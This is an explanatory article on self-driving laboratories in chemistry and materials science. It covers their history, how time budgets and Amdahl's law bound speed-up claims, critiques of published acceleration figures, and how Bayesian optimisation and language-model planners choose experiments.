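# Self-driving laboratories in chemistry and materials science: how far they can shorten the research cycle

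## What a self-driving laboratory does

A self-driving laboratory is an automated laboratory in which an algorithm selects experiments, machines run them, and the results guide the next selection. Chemists use these laboratories to raise reaction yields or find new molecules, and materials scientists use them to search for better solar-cell films, catalysts and battery electrolytes. Researchers also use the terms autonomous laboratory, robot scientist and materials acceleration platform, which overlap heavily in meaning. People still set the objective, such as finding the best value of a material property, and the software and automated hardware work together towards it (Canty, Bennett and colleagues, *Science acceleration and accessibility with self-driving labs*, 2025).

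The main appeal of a self-driving laboratory is speed. Research on a new material or reaction repeats the same cycle many times: someone decides what to make, makes it, measures it, interprets the result and decides what to make next. A machine can run this cycle at night and at weekends, and a good algorithm may need fewer rounds to reach the goal. How much time this saves depends on the chemistry and the equipment, as following one sample through the cycle shows.

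### One sample through the loop

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* describes about the simplest self-driving laboratory that still handles real liquids, built by Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026). Its robot has to match a colour using plain water and red, yellow and blue solutions made from grocery-store food colouring. It has to find a mixture that absorbs light in the same way as a target mixture.

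By the thirteenth sample of a run, the software has the recipes and results of twelve random mixtures. The planner, meaning whatever chooses the next experiment (an algorithm, a language model or a person), designs the next one. Here it is Bayesian optimisation, which chooses experiments using a statistical model that predicts both the result and its uncertainty. It selects four volumes that add up to 250 microlitres. The robot arm picks up a clean pipette tip, dispenses the liquids into one of 96 small wells in a plastic plate, and mixes them by drawing the liquid up and pushing it out again. An absorbance reader then measures how much light the mixture absorbs at three wavelengths. The software compares the three readings with those of the target and counts a match if the differences fall within the reader's stated accuracy. It adds the new recipe and readings to the other twelve, the planner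 updates its model, and the robot starts on the fourteenth mixture without anyone having touched the apparatus.

Each sample took about 4.5 minutes of physical work and about 16 seconds of planning, so moving and measuring liquid took up roughly 94% of the time. A run of 48 samples lasted about four hours. Qin and colleagues did six runs on the same hardware, three planned by Bayesian optimisation and three by a large language model, Claude Opus 5.

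A laboratory with a harder problem goes through the same steps, but each can take more time or work. Making a ceramic may take hours in a furnace, and analysing it involves working out which crystals have formed.

### Cycle, campaign, latency and throughput

Four terms recur in discussions of how fast such a laboratory is. A cycle is one pass through designing, making, measuring and analysing a sample or a batch of samples. A campaign is a series of cycles toward one goal, so each dye run was a campaign of 48 cycles. Latency is the time from choosing an experiment to having its result. Throughput is the number of experiments finished per unit of time.

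The dye robot handles one sample at a time, so its throughput follows directly from its latency. At a little under five minutes per result, it produces about twelve results an hour. When a machine handles samples in batches, throughput also depends on the batch size. For example, a hypothetical oven that holds sixteen samples and needs eight hours for a firing has a latency of eight hours and a throughput of two samples an hour, or 48 a day, ignoring the time for loading and measuring. Although this averages one result every half hour, all sixteen results arrive together at the end of the eight hours.

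This matters because a planner can learn only from results it already has. The oven finishes 48 samples in a day, as many as a whole dye campaign, but the planner can change course only twice, after the first load and after the second. It has to choose all sixteen samples in a load from the same results. If it fired one sample at a time to learn from each result before choosing the next, the 48 samples would take sixteen days. A second oven would double the throughput but leave the latency at eight hours. A shorter firing would improve both, if the chemistry allows it.

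Quoted throughputs also need care, because they may be theoretical maximums. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, recommend that laboratories report both theoretical and demonstrated throughput. One of their group's systems could take more than 1,200 measurements an hour at full speed, but the rate was closer to 100 with the longer reaction times they studied.

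### Automation, screening and cloud laboratories

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes self-driving laboratories from automated ones by a closed feedback loop in which the machinery also selects and interprets the experiments. Much laboratory equipment is automated but does not do this. A hospital analyser or a pipetting robot, for example, repeats a protocol that someone wrote beforehand, whatever the results.

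High-throughput screening tests many preplanned samples at once. Pharmaceutical companies built robotic lines to run large libraries of compounds through a biological test. The related practice of combinatorial chemistry makes many variants of a compound or material side by side. According to *ChemOS* (Roch, Häse and colleagues, 2020), it differs from a self-driving laboratory essentially in that the chemist designs the campaign before it starts. In the dye task, for example, if each of the four volumes can change in steps of 10 microlitres, there are 3,276 possible mixtures, which would need 35 plates. A screen would test all of them or a sample fixed in advance, whereas the Bayesian planner matched its first target with the 21st mixture. But screening may well finish sooner where samples are cheap and quick to make in parallel, because the plate reader can measure all 96 wells of a plate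 together.

Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, reserve the term "cloud laboratory" for a laboratory that subscribers control remotely by submitting detailed commands as code. The subscribers choose the experiments, and technicians do by hand whatever is too awkward to automate. This arrangement can raise throughput even when people choose the experiments. Emerald Cloud Lab, one of the largest such companies, reports 46,620 analytical samples a year for a fully used subscription, compared with 8,880 for a traditional laboratory, though that is a vendor's figure for its own product. A cloud laboratory becomes self-driving when software chooses the experiments. In a 2024 project called SAMPLE, a program in Philip Romero's group at the University of Wisconsin chose which enzyme variants to test, and robots at the cloud laboratory Strateos built the genes, produced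 the proteins and measured them.

The label "self-driving" also covers very different amounts of human work. Volk and Abolhasani call a system piecewise if a person transfers the data to the algorithm and takes its choice of experiment back to the bench. In a semi-closed loop, the software and the apparatus communicate directly, but someone still has to take measurements or reset the equipment. A closed loop needs no human intervention in normal operation. One of Tobias and Wahab's notable examples is a 2022 system for a common carbon-joining reaction, in which researchers dispensed the liquids, loaded the vials and did the analysis manually. To check a claim about saved time, a reader therefore needs to know which steps people performed and whether the reported time includes them.

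### The machines

The hardware depends on the kind of sample and largely determines the latency. For solids that form only at high temperature, robot arms carry powders from a mixing station to furnaces and then to an X-ray diffraction instrument, which identifies crystals by the pattern of X-rays they scatter. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory works this way. For reactions and mixtures in solution, a liquid handler dispenses measured volumes into well plates, as the dye robot does.

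A flow reactor pumps reagents through a narrow channel, where they react on the way to a detector. The software starts a new experiment by changing the pump rates or the temperature, so there is no vessel to load. A thin-film line coats a surface with a liquid, dries or heats the film, and measures its optical and electrical properties. Ada, at the University of British Columbia, does this with a modular set of instruments. LineOne, a much larger line at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, links 150 automated devices to make and test organic solar cells.

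In 2020, researchers at the University of Liverpool took another route, using a mobile robot that moves around a laboratory and operates the equipment in place of a researcher. It performed 688 experiments in eight days in search of a better catalyst for making hydrogen from water.

### A short history

By the 1970s, chemists were letting computers choose experimental settings. Their usual tool was the simplex algorithm, which needs no theory of the chemistry. With two variables, such as temperature and flow rate, it tests three combinations, discards the worst, and tries a new one on the opposite side of the remaining two. Repeating this moves the trials towards better results. *Performance of the super modified simplex* (1977) describes a refined version that reached the optimum on a computer-controlled flame spectrophotometer with fewer measurements than earlier variants. For the doctoral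 thesis *Computer-assisted optimization in analytical chemistry*, Parker (1978) built an interface between a computer and laboratory instruments and used it on problems such as a chemical test for calcium. By 1988, software was controlling a robot arm and a spectrophotometer to optimise reactions of drug molecules. Tobias and Wahab regard this system as the first published self-driving laboratory for reaction optimisation.

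Then the work almost stopped. Tobias and Wahab connect this with the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when interest and investment in artificial intelligence fell. *New Software for Chemistry Applications* (2004), a dissertation from North Carolina State University, offers the more practical explanation that workstations running many reactions in parallel, with no decision-making, quickly eclipsed the early adaptive systems, which ran reactions one at a time. The two explanations are compatible, but the second is more useful for judging present systems because high throughput can again beat clever selection wherever parallel experiments are cheap.

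The Robot Scientist Adam revived the idea in biology. Its makers commissioned it at the end of 2005 to find the genes for "orphan" enzymes, which biologists knew existed in yeast but could not match to a gene (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, 2010). Adam's software combined a logical model of yeast metabolism with genetic databases to propose candidate genes. Its robots grew yeast strains that lacked particular genes, and the software used the growth measurements to revise the probability of each hypothesis. Adam could start about 1,000 new experiments a day (*Representation of research hypotheses*, 2011). In 2009 the team reported that Adam had identified three genes for an enzyme that yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine, and manual experiments confirmed its conclusions. The microbiologist Bernard Dixon objected to the exaggerated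 headlines, pointing out that the accuracy of Adam's conclusions depended on the extensive biological model that people had supplied.

Materials science had its own early closed loop in 2007, in a flow reactor on a chip that made cadmium selenide nanoparticles. A detector recorded the particles' fluorescence, software converted each spectrum into a single "dissatisfaction coefficient", and a search algorithm set the next flow rates and temperature to lower it. King, who led the work on Adam, credits its successor Eve, a drug-screening robot from 2015, with establishing the architecture of the modern self-driving laboratory. That seems to give Eve too much credit, since the nanoparticle reactor had closed the same kind of loop eight years earlier. In 2016 a team including US Air Force researchers published results from ARES, an autonomous system for growing carbon nanotubes. Wright-Patterson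 Air Force Base's *Disrupting the research process* states a goal of research "100 times faster".

Self-driving laboratories have spread quickly since then. Ada and the Liverpool robot both date from 2020. Coscientist followed in 2023 and used the language model GPT-4 to plan chemical experiments and write the code to run them. A collaboration of at least nine institutions on three continents later divided one campaign among five laboratories under a central planner and found 21 new materials for organic lasers. The dye robot of 2026 consists of commercial instruments, so a group with enough money can now buy most of what earlier teams had to build.

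### What decides the time saved

Whether any of these machines shortens a project depends on three things. One is how many experiments the project needs. On the dye robot, Bayesian optimisation matched the first target after 21 mixtures and the language model after 10, which took about 100 minutes and about 48 minutes respectively on identical hardware.

Another is how long each experiment takes and how much it costs. If those samples had to go through the illustrative eight-hour oven one at a time, 21 would take a week and 10 would take more than three days, however fast the planner was. Ovens, reagents and staff also cost money, so the budget may run out before the time does.

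A laboratory's progress also depends on how many candidates work when it tries to make them. Any dye recipe gives a coloured liquid, but a crystal or molecule that looks promising in computer calculations may not form, or may form without the predicted property. If one candidate in five works (an illustrative figure), the laboratory has to attempt five on average for each success, spending experiments, time and money on all of them.

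## Where the time in a research cycle goes

To estimate how much time a self-driving laboratory can save, one must know how long each stage of the research cycle takes without it. A time budget lists every stage and the hours it takes. The dye robot spends 16 seconds of a nearly five-minute cycle on planning, so a planner that needed no time would make the cycle only about 6% faster.

### Drawing up a time budget

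Canty and colleagues describe a sequence of steps that can serve as a checklist for adding up the time in a research cycle. The laboratory designs the experiment, mixes the starting materials, runs the reaction or assembles the sample, prepares the product for measurement, measures it, analyses the data and revises the plan. Samples also wait between steps, for example on a shelf until an instrument is free, and the total has to include that time.

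A research cycle consists of hands-on time, when a person has to be working; machine time, when a furnace or instrument runs by itself; and waiting time, when nothing happens to the sample or its data. A robot can take over hands-on work, but it cannot make a ceramic form faster in the furnace. That requires changing the heating or the chemistry. Better scheduling can remove some of the waiting without new equipment.

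Much of the waiting comes from ordinary working hours. Someone who works 40 hours a week is present for about a quarter of the week. If a furnace finishes at six on a Friday evening, the sample sits for more than 60 hours until Monday morning. A robot could unload it at once, so running continuously can shorten a project even if the robot is slower than a person at every task. Research also stalls until someone analyses the data, designs the next experiment or coordinates equipment at different sites, according to *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025).

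*Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023) gives measured times for a small robotic laboratory that mixed colours. The laboratory ran for 8 hours 12 minutes without human input, at about four minutes per colour. Mixing took 5 hours 10 minutes, and moving samples between instruments took the other 3 hours 2 minutes, or 37% of the run.

Waiting can take up most of a project once it depends on other organisations. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites a protein-engineering project that took six months, including shipping delays. Its researchers thought better planning could have cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. In another study the paper cites, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a review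 in each round. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, adds hiring, visas and legal agreements between universities to the sources of delay. These delays count when estimating how fast a field advances, but not when estimating only how fast a robot works.

A speed-up is a ratio, so the budget also needs a stated baseline, which is the time the same work takes by another method, such as one chemist working by hand, a team with a pipetting robot, or the laboratory's own previous campaign. The choice of baseline can change the speed-up a great deal. Hebenstreit and colleagues compare the Liverpool mobile robot's 688 experiments in eight days with an estimated half a day per experiment by hand, or 344 days in total, which makes the robot about 40 times faster. But the robot's workflow handled 16 samples in parallel, and a chemist who also worked in batches would need much less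 than 344 days. Hebenstreit and colleagues therefore recommend comparing robots with suitably advanced alternatives as well as with a person doing one sample at a time. They also recommend including the fixed cost of setting up the automation, which may outweigh the benefit in a small project.

### Amdahl's law

Once the time budget is complete, Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when only part of the process gets faster. The formula is named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl.

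Suppose a cycle takes a time T, and a fraction p of that time goes to stages that a new machine makes k times faster. Those stages used to take pT and now take pT/k. The other stages still take (1 − p)T. The new cycle time is therefore

T × ((1 − p) + p/k).

The speed-up S is the old time divided by the new one. T cancels out, leaving

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/k).

As k grows, the term p/k shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). The speed-up can't exceed this limit, however much the chosen stages improve, because the other stages still take as long as before. *AI Tax* (2020) describes a data-centre application in which the detection stage spends 42% of its time on AI computation, so even an infinitely fast AI chip would make that stage only about 1.7 times faster.

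The law can also be used to check a claimed speed-up. If a cycle has become S times faster, the stages that did not change can have taken at most 1/S of the original time. A tenfold speed-up, for example, is possible only if the unchanged stages took no more than a tenth of the original time.

The formula assumes that the stages run one after another. If a laboratory analyses one batch while the next is in the furnace, faster analysis may not raise throughput, because the furnace still limits how many batches the laboratory can finish. But the results would reach the planner sooner. The bottleneck for throughput can therefore differ from the bottleneck for latency.

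### An illustrative 100-hour cycle

The following cycle for making and testing a ceramic uses invented round numbers. It assumes that the stages do not overlap and that staff work in shifts, so nights add no waiting.

| Stage (illustrative) | Kind of time | Baseline, hours | Free design and analysis, hours | Faster handling as well, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Hands-on | 10 | 0 | 0 |
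| Preparation | Hands-on | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Furnace | Machine | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Measurement | Machine | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Analysis | Hands-on | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting | Waiting | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | | 100 | 80 | 38 |
| Speed-up | | 1 | 1.25 | 2.6 |

Software can take over design and analysis more easily than the other stages. Together they take 20 hours, so p is 0.2. If software did them ten times as fast as a person, the whole cycle would be 1.22 times as fast. If it did them instantly, the cycle would still be only 1.25 times as fast, so speeding up the software beyond ten times would add little.

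The last column adds a robot that cuts preparation from 20 hours to 4, a measurement routine that takes 8 hours instead of 16, and scheduling that reduces waiting from 20 hours to 2. The cycle now takes 38 hours, which is 2.6 times faster, and the furnace's share of it rises from 24% to 63%. Even if every other stage took no time, the cycle would still last 24 hours, so the furnace limits the speedup to about 4.2 times.

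The new breakdown of hours also helps in deciding where to spend money next. Halving the remaining 14 hours outside the furnace would bring the speed-up to 3.2. Halving the firing time would bring it to 3.8, if the ceramic still formed properly. Chemists can sometimes cut firing time by much more than half. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated materials platform that reportedly shortened sintering, the step in which heat fuses a powder into a solid, from between two and six hours to ten minutes.

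Hebenstreit and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to a hypothetical three-year biomedical project with 24 months of thinking and writing, 9 months of laboratory work that machines could accelerate, and 3 months of biological processes that cannot be sped up. If the thinking and writing became 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project would take 3.6 months, a tenfold gain. The biological processes would then take up 83% of the project, compared with 8% before. If only the thinking and writing became faster, the project would still take about a year. The tenfold gain may be an overestimate, because Hebenstreit and colleagues took their speedup factors from the upper range of published results. Seven of the eight senior researchers they consulted thought the factor for carrying out experiments was too high.

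### From one cycle to a whole campaign

If the rounds of a campaign run one after another, then

campaign time = number of sequential rounds × latency of each round.

The speedups from shorter cycles and fewer rounds therefore multiply. Suppose a campaign takes 20 rounds of the original 100-hour cycle, or 2,000 hours (about 12 weeks). The 38-hour cycle would reduce this to 760 hours. A better planner that needed only 5 rounds would reduce it to 500 hours on the old equipment. With both improvements, the campaign would take 190 hours, or about eight days. Cutting the cycle time by a factor of 2.6 and the number of rounds by a factor of 4 makes the campaign about 10.5 times faster.

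The 1.25 in the table understates what good software can do, because it counts only the hours saved by faster decisions. Better decisions would also remove whole rounds, including their furnace time. In *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, Hur and Lee (2026) propose an AI agent meant to reduce both the number of rounds and the length of each. It would use domain knowledge and past results to suggest more informative experiments, and would replace some slow measurements with predictions from quick ones. For example, a hardness test can often predict the tensile strength of a metal within one alloy family, so the agent would request a full tensile test only when the prediction was too uncertain. Hur and Lee are building a metal-printing laboratory to test this approach, but have not yet reported how much time it saves.

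The two factors are not fully independent. Canty and colleagues note that measurement quality can greatly affect how many experiments a laboratory needs to reach a solution. A quick but noisy test may shorten each round but add so many rounds that the whole search takes longer. In the hardness example, hidden pores can make a metal fail early under tension without affecting its hardness, so the quick test could steer the planner towards samples that fail early.

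Campaigns also include work outside the rounds. If the illustrative campaign needed another 500 hours to set up the equipment and check the final product, making the rounds 10.5 times faster would cut the total from 2,500 hours to 690, a speed-up of only 3.6. Amdahl's law also applies to the campaign as a whole.

### What the headline claims measure

Reported speedups from self-driving laboratories range from 2 times to 1,000 times, according to *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The range is wide partly because many groups don't measure a baseline, which requires a second campaign run in the ordinary way and uses up experiments without advancing the science. Of the 111 studies that Adesiji and colleagues examined, only 40% reported a direct effort to benchmark performance, and the most common method was to replay a campaign on data from earlier experiments.

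The figures also measure different things. Some compare the number of experiments needed to reach a target (the acceleration factor), while others compare samples per day, the length of a campaign or the years before a product reaches the market. Hebenstreit and colleagues break down one projected speedup of 10 to 100 times into a factor of 2 from robotics, 5 to 20 from better choice of experiments, up to 100 from faster chemical processes and 2 to 3 from continuous operation. Multiplying the highest values would give 12,000. The projection is rightly far lower, because running a reaction 100 times faster shortens only the reaction stage.

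**Samples per day.** Sisson (2026) writes in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the A-Lab "iterates at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher", but gives no baseline. Berkeley Lab's *Meet the autonomous lab of the future* (2023) made a similar claim, that the A-Lab can process 50 to 100 times as many samples a day as a person. Such an increase in throughput is plausible with enough parallel equipment. A hundredfold reduction in latency would be much harder to believe, because the 100-hour cycle, which includes 24 hours in the furnace, would have to finish in one hour. Neither figure reflects the later dispute over what the A-Lab had made.

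A similar difficulty affects Fast-Cat, a self-driving laboratory for studying catalysts. NC State's *AI-Driven Lab Speeds Catalysis Research* credits it with producing more information in five days than conventional testing does in six months. The two periods differ by a factor of about 36, but information is harder to count than days or samples. A publication of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences argues that autonomous laboratories should be judged by how much faster people learn from them, rather than by experiments or terabytes per day. This standard is better but much harder to measure.

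*The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang et al., 2026) reports that a team found a catalyst for turning carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics, in 5 weeks instead of an estimated 60, which would be 12 times faster. Edward Sargent worked on both the article and the original study, so this is partly his account of his own results.

In *Accelerated discovery of CO2-to-C3-hydrocarbon electrocatalysts with human-in-the-loop*, Kim, Mahesh and colleagues (2025) searched combinations of 15 elements for catalysts. A robot made 60 catalysts in about 28 hours, and a set of ten electrolysis cells ran 30 catalysts in 2.1 hours. The 2.1 hours include collecting 90 gas samples but not analysing them, which an automated instrument did afterwards. Kim and colleagues identify this analysis as the main limit on throughput. The team began with 120 catalysts and then ran five main rounds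 of 30. After each round, people edited the machine-learning model to reflect their knowledge of the chemistry, so the campaign was not fully autonomous.

Kim and colleagues simulated the conventional campaign rather than running it, using a model trained on their own results, with batches of six and a pace of 12 catalysts a week. The simulated campaign took about 34 weeks to find a catalyst that passed their threshold for propylene production, about 7 times as long as the self-driving laboratory's 5 weeks. Huerta and colleagues give a figure of 60 weeks without explaining it. A laboratory working at the simulated pace would test 720 catalysts in that time. If the 5 weeks cover only the main rounds, testing the starting set of 120 catalysts at 30 a week would add another 4 weeks.

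At two batches a week, the simulated conventional campaign needed about 68 rounds of half a week each. If the team's 5 weeks correspond to its five main rounds, each round took a week, twice as long as a conventional one. The team's campaign was still faster because it needed far fewer rounds, with five times as many catalysts in each and a better model for choosing them.

Kim and colleagues' own headline figure of 165 times compares scores that combine several indicators, including data throughput and the amount of human work, not calendar times. The new equipment accounts for a factor of about 33 and the human edits to the model for about 5. *Northwestern researcher Edward Sargent applies AI to accelerate energy science discovery* (2026), a profile from Northwestern's Trienens Institute, describes the discovery process as "about 165 times faster". If that applied to calendar time, 34 weeks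 would shrink to about 35 hours, but at the reported rate the robot would need about 70 hours just to make the 150 catalysts in the main rounds.

**Time to market.** The Acceleration Consortium, a research group at the University of Toronto, makes the broadest claim. Its web page *What is an SDL?* states that bringing a new material to market takes an average of 20 years and $100 million, and that self-driving laboratories can cut this to as little as one year and $1 million. The Consortium gives no source for these figures, and it compares an average with a best case. The one year would also have to include every step that a laboratory cannot speed up, such as building a production line and satisfying regulators and customers.

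The Consortium's claim is clearly unrealistic in some industries. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what slows down commercial aviation, where new designs need prototypes, thousands of hours of physical tests and regulatory approval. By Amdahl's law, even perfect AI would then make the process only about 1.4 times faster. The share will be larger for a material that needs little testing, but the claim requires at least 95%.

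Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a robotic chemistry system that made a library of 20 compounds in 72 hours, compared with 120 hours by manual methods, reportedly with similar quality. This 1.7-fold speed-up is much less striking than a 165-fold one, but the claim is narrower and easier to interpret because it compares elapsed time for the same task.

### Questions to ask about a speed claim

- **What does the number count?** It may refer to samples per day, experiments needed, staff hours, the length of a campaign or the time to market. A laboratory can improve one of these a hundredfold and barely change another.
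- **What is the baseline, and did anyone measure it?** If it is an estimate or a simulation, look for the assumed pace of work, the batch size and the number of hours worked each week.
- **When does the clock start and stop?** Check whether the time includes building the equipment, making a starting set of samples, repairs, and confirming the final result.
- **Which stages became faster, and what share of the original time did they take?** Amdahl's law then gives the largest speed-up that is possible.
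- **How many rounds had to run one after another, and how long did each take?** Multiplying the two gives a campaign time to compare with the one reported.
- **Does the figure describe a typical campaign or the best one?** A best case should have another best case as its baseline.

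## How many experiments the planner saves

The planner shortens a campaign mainly by reducing the number of rounds. Almost all published measurements of this saving come from laboratories that use Bayesian optimisation, although some groups now use language models instead or combine the two.

### How Bayesian optimisation chooses an experiment

Bayesian optimisation starts from a few results, such as those from the dye robot's 12 random mixtures. The software fits a surrogate model to these results and uses it to predict the results of untested recipes. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results. It also gives a standard deviation for each prediction, which measures the prediction's uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near recipes the robot has already measured and larger further away. The dye robot's software used three Gaussian processes,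 one for the absorbance at each wavelength.

Next, an acquisition function combines the prediction and its uncertainty into one score for each possible experiment. A common one is expected improvement. Suppose the laboratory wants the highest possible result and the best so far is f*. If a new experiment beats f*, the improvement is the difference between the two. Otherwise the improvement is zero. If the model predicts a result μ with a standard deviation σ, the average improvement is

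EI = (μ − f*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − f*)/σ.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The first term favours recipes with good predictions, and the second favours recipes the model is uncertain about.

Suppose a reaction's best yield so far is 70%. The model predicts 72% for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and 68% for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 10. The expected improvement is 2.2 points for A and 3.1 for B. The planner therefore tests B, which has only a 42% chance of beating the record but could beat it by a lot.

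After the experiment, the software refits the model with the result. If B yields only 65%, the model predicts with fairly high confidence that similar recipes are poor too. Their expected improvement drops almost to zero, so the planner moves on to A. The cycle repeats until the laboratory reaches its target or runs out of budget.

Another common acquisition function, the upper confidence bound, adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the prediction, and the planner picks the experiment with the highest total. A planner can also take into account what each experiment costs, or start from a simulation instead of a model with no data.

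### Why large batches teach the planner less

A planner has to choose a whole batch based on the same results. The 16 highest-scoring recipes are often nearly identical, so batch versions of the method spread the samples out.

Batching can still save time. Suppose a planner needs 40 experiments if it chooses them one at a time and 80 if it chooses them in batches of 16 (illustrative figures). With the oven described earlier, which takes eight hours per firing, 40 separate firings take 320 hours, or about 13 days, while five batches of 16 take 40 hours. Batching uses twice as many samples but finishes in an eighth of the time, so it is the better choice unless the samples are very expensive. Putting all the samples into one batch would turn the campaign into an ordinary screen, because the planner would have no earlier results to use in choosing them.

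The best batch size may also depend on the planner. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that language models working without Bayesian optimisation did best when they chose one experiment at a time.

### Acceleration and enhancement factors

Researchers use two main measures of how much a planner helps. Both compare it with a reference strategy, such as choosing experiments at random. As Adesiji and colleagues define it, the acceleration factor for a target result y is

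AF(y) = n_ref / n_planner,

where n_ref and n_planner are the numbers of experiments that the reference strategy and the planner need to reach y. The enhancement factor after n experiments is

EF(n) = best result of the planner / best result of the reference strategy.

On the dye robot's first target, the language model needed 10 mixtures and Bayesian optimisation needed 21, an acceleration factor of 2.1. On the third target, the language model needed 11, while Bayesian optimisation had not found a match after 48. The factor was therefore at least 4.4, but its exact value is unknown. This problem is common because a weak reference strategy may never reach the target within the budget.

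The acceleration factor depends on the target. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, it rose throughout the campaign and was highest when the target was the best possible result. A team that picks its target after seeing the results can therefore make its planner look better.

The enhancement factor needs no target, but it has an upper limit. One random experiment typically gives the median result, so the factor can't exceed the best possible result divided by the median. If the median yield is 40% and the best possible yield is 90%, for example, the limit is 2.25. The factor also depends on the zero point of the scale. If a planner finds a material stable up to 120 °C and random sampling finds one stable up to 100 °C, the enhancement factor is 1.2 in degrees Celsius but only 1.05 in kelvins. The acceleration factor is the same on both scales, so it is usually the better measure for estimating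 time.

### What random sampling would achieve

Random sampling is a useful reference because its typical progress follows from a short formula. Let F(y) be the share of all possible experiments that give a result of y or lower. A single random experiment then has a probability F(y) of giving no more than y. If the experiments are independent, the probability that n of them all give no more than y is F(y) multiplied by itself n times, or F(y)^n. The typical best result after n experiments, y_n, is the one that the laboratory has an even chance of exceeding:

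1/2 = F(y_n)^n.

For a result in the top 1%, F is 0.99. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1/2) / ln(0.99) ≈ 69.

A laboratory that chooses experiments at random needs about 69 of them for a 50% chance of at least one result in the top 1%. A planner with an acceleration factor of 6 would need a sixth as many, or about 12. With an oven that fires one sample every eight hours, the planner would take 4 days instead of 23.

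Rarer results take proportionally more experiments. A 50% chance of a result in the top 0.1% takes about 693 random experiments, or about 116 if the planner reduces the number by a factor of 6. Greater certainty also takes more experiments. A 95% chance of a result in the top 1% takes about 300 random experiments.

The planner's starting set counts towards its total. The dye robot's 12 random mixtures would use up all 12 experiments allowed in the example, with only an 11% chance of including a result in the top 1%. With a starting set of that size, a factor of 6 is possible only for harder targets. A reader who applies a published factor to a new project should check that the target is about as rare as the one in the original study.

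### What published comparisons found

Adesiji and colleagues found 63 benchmarks in 42 studies of self-driving laboratories. The reported acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. They tended to be higher when there were more settings to adjust, such as temperature or the amount of an ingredient. This makes sense because each added setting multiplies the number of possible recipes, and random sampling doesn't use earlier results to choose which recipe to try next.

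The enhancement factor peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per dimension, so in a problem with four settings, the planner's lead over random sampling would be largest after about 40 to 80 experiments. Before that, the planner has little data to learn from, and afterward random sampling gradually catches up. The planner may keep finding better results after the peak, so reaching it is not in itself a reason to stop experimenting.

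In the review's simulations, a planner needed more experiments to find a narrow peak than a broad one, and the number grew in proportion to the peak's steepness. Noisy measurements increased the number further, especially for narrow peaks.

The comparisons use three sources of data. In a physical comparison, a team runs both campaigns in the laboratory. In a replay, the planner chooses from a table of finished experiments and receives the recorded results. A computational comparison uses a simulation instead of a laboratory. Replays require no new experiments, so a team can repeat them thousands of times, but the planner can choose only experiments that someone has already done. The 33 acceleration factors that the review lists individually divide as follows.

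| Source of results | Number of factors | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical comparison | 7 | 18 | 2.5 to 56 |
| Replay | 19 | 5 | 1.3 to 100 |
| Computation | 7 | 7.4 | 1.3 to 25 |

The physical comparisons have the highest median factor, but seven values are too few to show that planners do better in real laboratories. Three of the seven come from one group's work on the toughness of mechanical structures, and four compare the planner with a grid or another evenly spread set of samples. High factors may also be more likely to be published, because a team whose planner saved few experiments has less reason to report the comparison.

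### How the baseline changes the answer

One of the highest factors from physical experiments, 37.5, comes from Smart Dope, a laboratory that optimised light-emitting nanocrystals. Bateni and colleagues first made 150 samples spread evenly over nine settings. The planner then beat the best of these within four more experiments, and 150 divided by 4 is 37.5. But the planner had learned from those 150 samples, and counting them brings its total to 154. The result shows that a few guided experiments can improve on a large survey, but not that a laboratory could have skipped the survey.

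A single campaign can also give different factors depending on the target. Gongora and colleagues compared a Bayesian planner with a grid of 600 mechanical designs, each tested three times. The planner reduced the number of experiments by a factor of 18 when the target was the grid's best result, and by a factor of 56 when the target was the best result the planner reached within a time budget.

The factor also depends on the size of the grid. With four settings, a grid with five values of each has 625 points, and one with ten values of each has 10,000. If the factor counts every point, a planner that needs 50 experiments would have a factor of 12.5 against the first grid and 200 against the second. These figures are illustrative, but grid size affects any comparison with a full grid.

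The highest factor in the review, 100, comes from Ada, the thin-film laboratory in British Columbia. Its planner had to balance the conductivity of palladium films against the temperature needed to make them. In a simulation that used a model built from Ada's earlier experiments, the planner did as well in 100 steps as random sampling did in 10,000.

### Planners compared with people

Without a planner, most laboratories would have a chemist who knows the subject choose the experiments, and few would choose them at random. Yet only a few of the published comparisons involve people.

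In the simplest comparison, experts and a Bayesian planner searched for the best synthesis temperature in a computer model. The experts needed 13 or 14 trials, about 1.3 times the planner's 10. A problem with only one setting to adjust leaves little room for improvement, so this is probably close to the least that a planner can save.

Shields and colleagues held a larger contest, in which a Bayesian optimiser and 50 expert chemists tried to raise the yield of a direct arylation, a reaction that joins two ring-shaped molecules. They chose from reactions that a high-throughput laboratory had already run, so the contest used existing results. According to Adesiji and colleagues, the chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the optimiser had overtaken their average by the fifteenth. The optimiser consistently reached yields above 99% within its 100 experiments. It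 found the best conditions within the first 50, and none of the chemists found them.

The chemists probably started ahead because they knew which conditions tend to work, while the optimiser had to learn this from results. A laboratory that could run only five experiments would therefore have done better on average with a chemist, but one that could run 50 would have done better with the optimiser, at least for this reaction.

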